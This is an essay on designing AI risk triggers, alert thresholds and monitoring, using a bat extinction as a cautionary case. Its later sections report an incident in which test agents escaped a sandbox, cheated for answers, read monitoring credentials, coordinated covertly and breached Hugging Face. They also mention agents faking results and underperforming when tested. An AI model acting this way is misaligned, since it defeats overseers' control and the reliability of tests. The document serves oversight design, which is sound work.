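The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat found only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. Biologists recorded its decline for 15 years and correctly predicted its extinction, but the government approved a rescue only weeks before the last bat disappeared. Martin, Nally and colleagues reconstructed the case in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (2012), using documents, interviews and their own involvement.

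The bat was still common in 1984. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 showed a marked decline, and Australia listed the species as Endangered in 2001. Its recovery plan, published in 2004, called for monitoring and for research into the cause. Biologists then monitored the bats intensively and found that numbers were still falling fast. In 2005, two scientific societies wrote to the environment minister about the decline, and some money for an investigation followed.

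In 2006 the government raised the bat's status to Critically Endangered, after a decline of more than 80% since 1994. The new classification matched the evidence, but the bat's protection still lagged behind. The scientific committee that recommended the change told the minister that radical action, such as captive breeding, might be necessary. The scientists monitoring the bats urged the minister to capture the remaining animals immediately, so that a population would survive while others worked out what was killing the bats in the wild.

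Nobody captured any bats that year or the next two. In January 2009, a feasibility study concluded that biologists knew enough to keep the species in captivity. By then as few as 20 bats remained, and the study predicted extinction by June unless an emergency capture began at once.

The minister, Peter Garrett, asked the scientific committee for advice, then chose to practise on a different bat species first. The Independent reported that Garrett considered capturing the pipistrelles an "unacceptably high" risk. According to The Courier's *At last Garrett goes in to bat for species*, the trial was to last three months and use a common relative from the Northern Territory. Techniques for keeping similar bats had existed for over 40 years. In February, Garrett also set up an expert working group to review the threats to the island's wildlife.

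The group sent its interim report on 28 June and recommended capturing the bats as soon as practicable. The government agreed on 1 July. Scientific American's *Last chance to save the Christmas Island bat fails* reports that eight scientists and a group of volunteers then spent four weeks on the island without catching a bat. They could find only one, and detectors last recorded its call on 26 August. In September Garrett announced that the rescue had failed. The Invasive Species Council's *Extinct Christmas Island pipistrelle* gives the same dates for the government's approval and the last call.

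The government took three days to decide after the working group reported. The delay came earlier, in the three years after scientists first recommended captive breeding and in the further rounds of advice during 2009. More frequent surveys would not have helped much. John Woinarski, a biologist in the working group, recalls in Australian Geographic's *'The first irretrievable failure of the EPBC Act'* that many biologists could see by 2002 or 2003 that the bat was heading for extinction around 2009, and told their superiors.

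Martin and colleagues compare the bat with the orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species in steep decline. The parrot's recovery plan, unlike the bat's, set out specific actions to follow from monitoring and research. The parrot also had a recovery team that included government agencies, scientists and volunteers and had met at least once a year since 1984. In March 2010, the team's analysis showed that the parrot would probably be extinct in the wild within three to five years. The team decided to enlarge the captive population and began urgent work within a day. It drafted a full plan within three weeks and took 21 more young birds into captivity over the next breeding season. On Christmas Island, the people who knew most about the bats could not act without approval from senior officials, and there was no equivalent team to press for it.

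The comparison has limits. The parrot had been bred in captivity since 1986, so its team was expanding an existing programme instead of starting one with the last 20 animals. Martin also told Mongabay, in *Island bat goes extinct after Australian officials hesitate* (2012), that people may care more about parrots than bats. Linda Lumsden and Andrew Burbidge, who co-wrote the paper, were directly involved in the events. Lumsden had surveyed the bats and warned of their extinction, and Burbidge sat on the working group. And a rescue in 2006 might have failed, since nobody had established the cause of the decline.

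Martin and colleagues concede this last point. They also accept that the government could have defended a decision to let the bat go extinct and spend the money on species with better prospects. But they found no sign that anyone had made that decision. Officials kept considering every option until it was too late for any of them. An AI developer does the same if it raises a model's risk classification but keeps offering the model with its old safeguards while committees discuss the new ones.

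### Failures, early signs and design rules

The table below lists rules for an AI risk process based on these failures. The rules are inferred from conservation, so an organisation should test them against its own experience.

| Failure | Early sign | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring leads to no action | Reports describe results, but no decision depends on them | Attach a specific action and a responsible person to every trigger point |
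| Study replaces action | A review ends by requesting another review | Set a deadline, and a default safeguard that applies if nobody decides in time |
| The policy makes vague promises | Phrases such as "as appropriate" stand where a threshold should be | State the measurement, the threshold and the response precisely enough for an outsider to check |
| People who see the danger cannot act | Staff repeat the same warning to several layers of management | Give someone close to the evidence the power to impose temporary restrictions |
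| The rating changes but the safeguards do not | A model has a new risk level and its old access rules | Track the lag until safeguards are working, as well as the lag until reclassification |
| Nobody can tell what worked | Several safeguards change at once | Stagger changes or keep a comparison group, where that is safe |
| Surprises disappear | Reports never mention a wrong prediction | Record predictions before each test, and reward staff who revise a judgement on good evidence |
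| Monitoring runs out of money | The budget covers the launch but not the following year | Fund monitoring for as long as the system is in use |
| The rules cannot follow the evidence | Staff agree that a rating is wrong but have no way to change it | Write down who can revise the rules, and on what evidence, for loosening as well as tightening |
| The process is adaptive in name only | Nobody can name a decision that monitoring changed | Before adopting the process, check that the decision recurs and that results can still change it |

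## Setting trigger points early enough

A precise trigger can still fire too late. The US Endangered Species Act protects a species only after the government lists it, and Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, point out that listing often comes well after the population has fallen below a viable level. They reviewed eight conservation plans in which agencies had committed in advance to act on particular monitoring results. People often liked the idea of triggers but disagreed about where to set them, which *Decision-making triggers, adaptive management, and natural resources law and planning* (2012) describes as the hardest question about triggers.

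An AI organisation has to choose what to measure and how much warning it needs. It can get that warning from an alert threshold, a trigger point set below a capability threshold to leave time to prepare.

### What a trigger can measure

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, gives the earliest warning because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act uses a level of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. But compute is a poor guide to harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that better algorithms may allow developers to build dangerous systems with less compute, so a compute trigger can miss small dangerous models and flag large harmless ones. The Forum considers compute at best a first filter. A developer can also get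 under the limit by training more efficiently. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) mentions DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks after training that cost under $6 million.

Experts mostly share the Forum's view. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 of them in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was 1.20 for the statement that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny got 0.68, though respondents from companies leaned slightly against it. (There may have been only about a dozen of them in that comparison, since their published averages are all multiples of one-twelfth.)

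Test scores are available later than compute measurements because they require a model to test, although a developer can test unfinished versions during training. They are more informative about harm, since a test can directly measure whether a model can carry out a step in an attack, but they don't show who will use the model or for what. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can keep scores low by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and a model that recognises a test may underperform without anyone intending it. The experts strongly agreed (1.21) that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate.

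Estimated risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity, is in principle the most direct measure. Aviation regulators set limits on estimated risk, but they have long records of failures to work from. An AI developer has to estimate many of the inputs, and if it lowers an assumed probability of misuse from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the estimated risk falls tenfold even though the model hasn't changed. Developers can estimate risk even before training, but early estimates involve the most guesswork. Schuett and colleagues' respondents wanted risk estimates to inform release decisions (1.22), but worried that companies would play risks down (1.44). They were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

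The Forum also describes a variant, proposed by Meta, that is based on outcomes. The developer lists intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. The word "uniquely" weakens the test, because once a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, no later model is unique and the trigger may never fire.

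Incidents track harm best, because they are harm or came close to it, but they also come last. Counting near misses and blocked attempts gives slightly earlier warning. An organisation can game an incident trigger by defining incidents narrowly or by not looking for them. The trigger is still worth having, because an incident can expose a danger that nobody had written a test for.

Changes in access or use are the easiest to catch early, because the organisation usually decides on them itself. It can require a review before it opens a model to a new group of users or gives an assistant permission to send email. For a deployer, these changes may be the most useful triggers. They affect how many people can use or misuse a model's abilities, though they don't show what those abilities are. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, 14 respondents suggested thresholds based on the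 number of users or the context of use.

An organisation can avoid an access trigger by making many changes that are each too small to count. One of Nie and Schultz's cases suggests also setting a trigger for cumulative change. On a gas field near Pinedale, Wyoming, the federal land agency had to respond if the mule deer population fell by 15%, compared with a reference area, either in a single year or cumulatively. An AI company could likewise require a review when its number of users grows by half, either in a month or since the last review. The starting point for measuring change also matters. The agency measured the deer against 2006, six years after drilling had intensified, and critics argued that this hid the earlier decline.

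The triggers work better together than alone because their weaknesses differ. Compute can determine which models to test closely, test scores can indicate which safeguards to prepare, and access changes can prompt a review even when the model is the same. Incidents can then reveal some of what the other triggers missed. The experts also supported using different metrics for different thresholds, with an average of 1.13.

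### Warnings before the limit

Nie and Schultz recommend a series of triggers instead of a single limit. A yellow trigger signals that a limit is getting closer, a red one marks the limit itself, and a green one allows an activity to expand. Montana's wolf plan, for example, permits an annual hunt when the state has more than 20 breeding pairs. AI companies could use green triggers to relax restrictions that have proved unnecessary.

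The rejected plan for the Columbia River dams had a yellow trigger for salmon. Each year, agencies compared the average number of wild adult fish over the last four years with the historical record. If an average that low had less than a 20% likelihood of occurring, it was a warning that a significant decline might be only one or two years away. If the likelihood was below 10%, the drop counted as a significant decline, and the plan called for rapid responses such as changing how the dams operated.

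Averaging over four years prevents one unusually bad season from causing a false alarm, but it also delays the alarm when a decline is real. If the number of fish halves in one year, the four-year average falls by only an eighth. The state of Oregon objected that salmon would already have declined to dangerous levels by the time the triggers fired, and that the triggers would then lead to plans and studies.

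Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes "early warning evaluations", which the company runs to judge how close a model is to each Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold. Testers give the model scaffolding and extra computing time to approximate what people will build with it. For each level, the company also sets an alert threshold, a yellow trigger that should fire if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. The company can base the alert on test results, expert opinion or other information. It may also test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up. These details come from version 3.1, dated 17 April, which was the newest version listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page in late July 2026.

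Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, for significant risks that can appear at lower levels of capability. These levels have their own safeguards and risk assessment, so they are more than an early warning of the critical level.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves more safeguards. If the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but it also lets the company dismiss a warning on its own judgement. The framework also sets no deadline for the response plan. Frontier Risk's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the continued reliance on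 internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The company's models have set off the alert for cyberattacks more than once. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a model that crossed the alert threshold for the first level of help with cyberattacks but did not reach the level itself. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro and, before it, Gemini 3 Pro. When successive models all reach the same alert, the company can no longer use it to judge how much closer each one is to the critical level. After the first crossing, the company needs a second, higher alert or more frequent tests.

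### Watching for precursor abilities

Developers can also get an early warning by looking for the skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls these "precursory capabilities" and wants frameworks to use them in place of broad capability thresholds. To carry out a serious cyberattack alone, for instance, a model might have to find an unknown flaw, turn it into a working attack, combine it with others and avoid detection. A developer could test for each skill separately and attach a safeguard to it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) also recommends that developers tell government AI safety institutes about a precursory capability as soon as they find it, before releasing the model.

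Specific skills are easier to test for, and easier for outsiders to verify, than "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase reasonable people can interpret differently. If a skill is necessary for a dangerous capability, its absence is also good evidence of safety. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, treats a model as very likely lacking the dangerous capability if it fails a prerequisite task even after testers have made a serious effort to get it to succeed.

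A model can have several of the necessary skills and still be unable to combine them, so precursors will cause some false alarms. They can also fail to give warning of a danger if the model finds a route that the experts left out, or if a new model acquires the last few skills all at once.

Pistillo accepts that experts may not agree on a list of precursors, and that the list would need frequent updates. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. If the length of task an AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, METR's current figure, it would double ten times in those three years, roughly a thousandfold increase. Pistillo proposes starting with the precursors that experts already agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, and standardising them later. That seems the only practical order. A company could start even sooner, with a short list for its own most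 serious threat.

### How far below the threshold to set the alert

Suppose a capability threshold is a number, T, and the capability doubles every d months. Three delays separate the moment a model passes the alert from the moment its safeguards work:

- I is the longest gap between tests. In the worst case, a model passes the alert just after a test, and nobody finds out until the next one.
- E is the time needed to judge the results.
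- L is the time needed to build the safeguards and put them in place.

If the alert is at level A, the capability will have grown to A × 2^((I+E+L)/d) by the time the safeguards are ready. To have them ready no later than the moment the capability reaches T, set that expression equal to T and solve for A:

A = T × 2^(−(I+E+L)/d)

Suppose the threshold is 40 hours on METR's time horizon, and that horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The 40-hour figure is invented, and no developer's framework uses it. An organisation that tests every month, takes half a month to judge the results and needs three months to build safeguards has a total delay of 4.5 months, or 1.25 doublings. It should set its alert at 40 × 2^(−1.25), or about 17 hours. A slower organisation, for which these steps take 3, 1 and 5 months, has a total delay of 9 months, or 2.5 doublings, and should set its alert at about 7 hours.

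Public models already reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. An organisation that adopted this threshold today would already be past both alerts, and the frontier would be only about two months from 40 hours. It should start on the safeguards immediately instead of waiting for a test result.

Each extra month of delay means the alert must be set about 18% lower, whichever of the three delays it comes from, so the organisation can shorten whichever delay is easiest to shorten. Often that will be L, because the organisation can design and test some safeguards before any model needs them. Setting the alert lower also works, but then the organisation will prepare for some dangers that are still a long way off.

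The alert level also depends heavily on the doubling time. With the same 4.5-month delay but a doubling time of seven months, the alert would be set at about 26 hours. If progress then sped up so that the capability doubled every 3.6 months, it would go from 26 hours to 40 in a little over two months, and the safeguards would arrive more than two months late.

The formula also shows a gap in Google DeepMind's definition. An alert that fires when a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment allows for I, but not necessarily for E or L. With monthly tests, allowing only for I would put the alert at 33 hours instead of 17. The company may well leave a wider margin in practice, since it says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

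### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes smooth growth, but capabilities often jump with each new model. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was roughly two and a half times the one for its predecessor. After a similar jump, the successor to a 16-hour model would reach 40 hours without any earlier model having set off the 17-hour alert. Testing unfinished versions during training makes the jumps between tests smaller. A developer that tests before release can also hold the new model back until the safeguards are ready, but that doesn't help with dangers during training or internal use. A deployer can't delay a supplier's release, but it can refuse to switch to the new model.

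**Measurement error.** The 12-hour estimate is below the 17-hour alert, but the top of its confidence interval, 66 hours, is far above the 40-hour threshold. One solution is to divide the alert by the factor by which the measurement is likely to be off. If the measured horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.3, for example, the alert falls from 17 hours to about 7. A less demanding option is to run more tests when the top of the interval crosses the alert, and add the more burdensome safeguards only when the best estimate crosses it.

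Before setting an alert, the organisation should check that its test still works well above that level. METR's older tasks were reliable only up to 16 hours, so they could not have shown whether a model had passed an alert set at 17 hours. Until the organisation has a harder test, it should treat a score near the current test's ceiling as having crossed the alert.

Most capability thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. For example, a model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A developer can't multiply that description by 2^(−1.25) to set an earlier trigger point. The difficulty is common across the industry, and in February the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still described setting and evaluating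 cyber thresholds as challenging.

METR's template suggests publishing two sets of scores for each description. The first is the developer's best estimate of how a model that had reached the threshold would score. The second is lower, and a model that scores below it has almost certainly not reached the threshold. The first set can be used as T, but the formula only suits measures that keep growing by a steady proportion. It doesn't suit the percentage of questions answered correctly, for example, because a model that scores 60% cannot double its score.

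Anthropic tried to set a safety margin in advance in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so a model that had just reached the warning level would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model reached that level just after one test, effective compute could grow fourfold before the next. Anthropic would then have only a further 1.5-fold increase in which to judge the results and build safeguards.

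The larger difficulty was knowing where a sixfold buffer begins. Testers would have had to estimate how a model with a sixth of a dangerous model's compute would score, without having a dangerous model for comparison. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. The new version called for informal forecasts of whether test results would improve before the next full round of testing. A forecast can reflect evidence that a fixed multiple leaves out, but an outsider can't easily check whether the margin was wide enough.

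Despite these problems, the formula is useful for checking whether a proposed alert is plainly too late. An organisation with only a verbal threshold can still add up its delays and compare the total with the time it expects to have.

### A template for one complete trigger

Judges reached opposite conclusions about triggers in two plans for the same California water projects. The first plan, for a small fish called the delta smelt, had clear monitoring, but the court found it insufficient because the trigger only started a process in which officials could choose whether to act. The court accepted the second plan, for salmon and related fish, which set water temperature limits at particular places. Exceeding those limits would violate the permit and reopen the review before officials announced the next year's water deliveries.

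The agency had to meet the second trigger before it could do something it wanted to do. Nie and Schultz find that courts are more willing to enforce monitoring when it is this kind of precondition. A developer can apply the same idea by requiring a completed test and a decision on its results before every release.

METR's template goes further by setting a default for when a company cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting an evaluation, that its security matches the model's capabilities. The company then halts further frontier development until it can confirm this. The template also requires the company to name one person with primary responsibility for running the tests and keeping safeguards in line with capabilities.

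The example below combines these ideas with the faster organisation's numbers from the illustration above.

| Part | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The test, the effort at elicitation and how often to run it | 50% time horizon with the best public tools, every month and before each release, on tasks that remain reliable up to at least 80 hours |
| Level | The result that fires the trigger | A best estimate of 17 hours or more, or a score near the test's ceiling |
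| Owner | One person with the authority to act, and a deputy | The head of model evaluation, who has no role in product launches |
| Deadline | A date for the decision and another for working safeguards | Two weeks after the test for the decision, then three months for the safeguards |
| Default action | What happens if a deadline passes | No wider access, and no further training of more capable models, until the safeguards work |

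The expert survey by Schuett and colleagues gives some support for keeping the owner out of product launches. Respondents agreed second most strongly with the warning that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), so the company should also publish the completed template, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

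The trigger should also state what may continue while the owner decides. In this example, existing users could keep their access during the first two weeks, but the company could not add new ones.

The formula uses the deadlines in the template to set the alert level, so when a deadline changes, the level should change too. If the safeguards turn out to need five months instead of three, the owner should lower the alert level to about 11 hours as soon as the delay becomes clear.

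## Monitoring capabilities between formal evaluations

A trigger point only works if somebody is measuring the relevant capability when a model reaches it. Formal tests rarely happen more than once a month. In between, training continues, staff use unreleased models, and customers find new uses for released ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to realise it.

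### How OpenAI missed the breach

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents left the sandbox largely to look for the test answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally and did not plan to release.

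A longer technical report from OpenAI, published on 26 August, lists several warnings that came before the breach or soon after it.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents taking a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
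| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and a day later linked its agents to the breach |

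The Hugging Face breach took place between 11 and 13 July, but agents had first got around the internet restrictions on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI linked them to the breach. The company accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Most of the table describes poor escalation, in which people noticed something but it did not lead to enough action. OpenAI also had a gap in coverage. Its second kind of monitoring examines a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it "considered the highest-risk workloads". The monitors did not run on the July tests. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's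 chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

That kind of mistake is hard to correct. OpenAI underestimated the model and monitored it less closely, so it missed the evidence that its judgement was wrong. An organisation should never use a rating alone to decide which models to monitor, because it needs monitoring to find out whether the rating is wrong. Every model that can run code or use tools needs a minimum level of monitoring, whatever its rating. The organisation can then use the rating to decide how much more to add.

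An organisation can also check its low-rated work with little effort by reading a random sample of records. If reviewers find no sign of trouble in 3,000 records, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of trouble is about 1 in 1,000, by the same rule as for a clean trial with trusted users. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise trouble.

Monitoring also has to continue while a task runs. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argued that OpenAI had relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. A long task can create new risks as the model gains tools or access, so Alabi wants a reassessment after each such change (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

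OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but a system usually does better on the incident that prompted its redesign than on the next one. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that detecting misbehaviour in one record is different from raising useful alerts across millions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. If it covered 30 million, or about 200,000 a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 20 false alarms daily. Staff also have to act on real alerts, which they did not do on 27 June.

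### What OpenAI changed, and what it costs

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, which OpenAI rates higher for cybersecurity risk, it requires this monitoring for all tool use.

The new rule would probably have covered the July tests, since the research model was comparable in scale to Sol. But the rule still depends on OpenAI's judgement of a model's capability. If OpenAI wrongly judged a future model to be slightly less capable than Sol, tests could again go unmonitored. The technical report sets a better goal of covering every workload in which a model is connected to tools.

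OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. If both steps took the full time, an agent could continue for an hour after detection. In July, one agent gave another a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

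The main problem in July, though, was a gap in monitoring coverage rather than slow review. OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents already reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, but nobody had applied that kind of monitoring to these tests.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) that it covers. The increase applies only to monitored inference, so if a developer monitored half of its inference at that rate, the overhead would be about 10% of its total inference compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost.

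To limit costs, the system runs simple detectors on every token the model produces and sends only suspicious cases to automated investigators, which need much more computing power. Other organisations could copy this approach.

No organisation should rely solely on monitoring models' written reasoning. Pachocki wrote in September that this method is becoming less effective, according to Fortune (2026). Organisations should also keep monitoring records and credentials for monitoring tools out of reach of the models they monitor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

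### What to watch, and who should watch it

The table below gives a suggested monitoring plan for a developer. The frequencies are judgements based on the current pace of AI progress, and an organisation whose systems change more slowly could monitor less often.

| What to watch | Signal | How often | Who | Trigger it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Scores on short capability tests, and rates of cheating or ignoring restrictions | Weekly during large runs | Evaluation team | Alert threshold, or a pause in the run |
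| Unreleased models in internal use | Results of the full pre-release tests, and records of tool use | Monthly for tests, continuously for tool use | Evaluation and security teams | Capability threshold, or limits on staff access |
| Behaviour in real use | Blocked misuse, and successes on tasks that tests suggested were too hard | Daily by software, weekly by people reading a sample | Safeguards team | New tests using the tools that users have |
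| Incidents and near misses | Any breach of a restriction, harmful or not | The same day | Head of incident response | Off-cycle review |
| Outside research | Better elicitation methods, or flaws in a test | Weekly | A named researcher | Repeat of the affected test |
| Competitors' releases | A rival model that is stronger in a dangerous capability | At each release | The same researcher | Check of the assumptions behind current ratings |

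OpenAI went back over checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from a run that contributed to the July research model. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had increased during the run. Anyone measuring those rates at the time could have seen the trend weeks earlier. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. Depending on severity, it would contain the model immediately, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next run.

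Unreleased models need the same tests as released ones, and sometimes need them sooner. In Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes running the existing pre-release tests on a company's best internal models. This requires the company to know which models it is running. OpenAI had reportedly shut down every workload involving the July model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint that was still in light use. Companies should therefore have an up-to-date inventory of models and checkpoints before they set a testing schedule.

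The safeguards team can compare real use with predictions made before release to tell whether the testers' elicitation was too weak. A deployer cannot see its supplier's checkpoints, so records of its own use are often the best evidence available.

Near misses are more common than a single famous incident might suggest. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. METR's count is a poor guide to how often this happens, since nobody knows how many cases went unrecorded, but the recorded cases are still useful for finding dangers that a company's own tests leave out.

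The competitor row matters even to a developer whose own model has not changed. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents used in July. Once they do, the developer needs to reassess any safeguard designed on the assumption that only well-funded attackers had such abilities.

Each source needs its own observer, but all observers should report to one shared log. The team that saw the forbidden internet access in late May had the right information, which the leaders who dealt with the July outage apparently lacked. Responders could at least have searched a shared log, though they might still have missed the connection.

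Outsiders can do some of the monitoring too. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk of agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using each company's most capable internal models at the time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers companies rather than individual models, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically rather than tied to model releases. METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently. It also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

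An assessment in March could not have covered the model behind the July breach, because OpenAI only began the relevant training runs in May and June. Periodic outside assessments can test how well a company's monitoring works, but they cannot replace it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot closer to this kind of test, started in November, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

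Regulators may learn less than these assessors do. Küsters argues that the July incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Regulators may therefore have to rely on companies to report dangerous internal tests voluntarily.

### When the measurements are wrong

Monitoring that covers every model can still produce wrong results if the tests are poor. The July incident is useful evidence on this because OpenAI has published an unusual amount about how its agents behaved.

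Weak elicitation can make test scores understate what AI systems can do. Testers usually measure a single agent with a limited amount of reasoning. The agents that drove the July breach used very large amounts of reasoning and shared discoveries and computing power through an improvised message board. OpenAI concluded that this took their abilities well beyond what a single agent might achieve. Testers should therefore try several levels of reasoning effort and, in a secure environment, groups of agents. If the success rate is still rising at the highest level of effort they can run, they should report the score as a lower bound.

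The instructions and software around a model also affect how it behaves. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure sometimes fell more than 100-fold. An organisation needs to test a model without safeguards to learn what it can do, and with them to learn what users are likely to see. It should not lower the capability rating based on the second test.

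If a test includes impossible tasks, testers may not notice when a model has reached the highest possible score. OpenAI's cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of those 198 may have no solution. If all of them were impossible, the highest possible score would be 700 out of 898, or 78%, and a model that reached it would wrongly appear to have room to improve. Testers can avoid this by confirming that each task has a solution and by adding harder tasks before scores level off.

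A second drawback of the unsolved tasks was that agents had most reason to look for another way to succeed on them, since they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

If test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Looking up answers during a test can also inflate the score. In July, some agents found the paper and code behind the test online, and most of them had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check whether an agent had used the intended solution, so it could have counted those answers as successes.

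Testers can keep a set of private questions, replace them regularly, and compare the model's scores on these with its scores on public questions of similar difficulty. If the model does much better on the public questions, the private score is more reliable. Testers should also read a sample of successful attempts to see how the model got its answers.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The July agents reasoned about how OpenAI would score them, and some continued attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that a correct answer was not enough. Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from realistic tasks and recording how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. They should then compare its behaviour in tests with records from real use. If the two differ, the organisation should base its safeguards on the worse behaviour until it can explain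 the difference.

### Recording the assumptions behind a rating

Estimating risk takes more than an accurate test score. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most evaluations use controlled conditions to make models easy to compare. A risk estimate also has to account for attackers who adapt, for defences, and for the several steps between an ability and actual harm. Risk assessors fill the gap with assumptions, for example about how often attackers attempt an attack, how much skill they need, and how well a safeguard works.

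The final number tends not to show these assumptions. Jackson and colleagues recommend tracking each one with its evidence and a confidence level, so that whoever maintains the estimate can see which assumptions new information has undermined. If the record also lists the events that would invalidate each assumption, those events can serve as trigger points for reviewing the estimate.

Here is an invented entry from a developer that tests cybersecurity skills in a sandbox.

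| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Agents in the test environment cannot reach the internet |
| Number in the risk estimate | 1 in 10,000 attempts to get out succeeds |
| Evidence | Staff tried to get out in April, with help from the best model then available, and failed |
| Confidence | Medium, because newer models may be better at it |
| Invalidating events | Any unauthorised connection, a large rise in cybersecurity scores, or a new service inside the environment |
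| Owner | Head of research security, who receives all network alerts |
| Response | Stop the affected tests the same day, and redo the estimate before they resume |

Suppose the developer expects 10 attempts a month. Its estimate is then

10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 escapes a month

or about one every 83 years. In the first month, one of the 10 attempts succeeds. The observed rate is 1 in 10, which would mean one escape a month, a thousand times the original estimate. A single success is weak evidence about the exact rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25% to 45%. But even the bottom of that interval is 25 times the assumed figure, so the developer can reject its assumption without knowing the right replacement.

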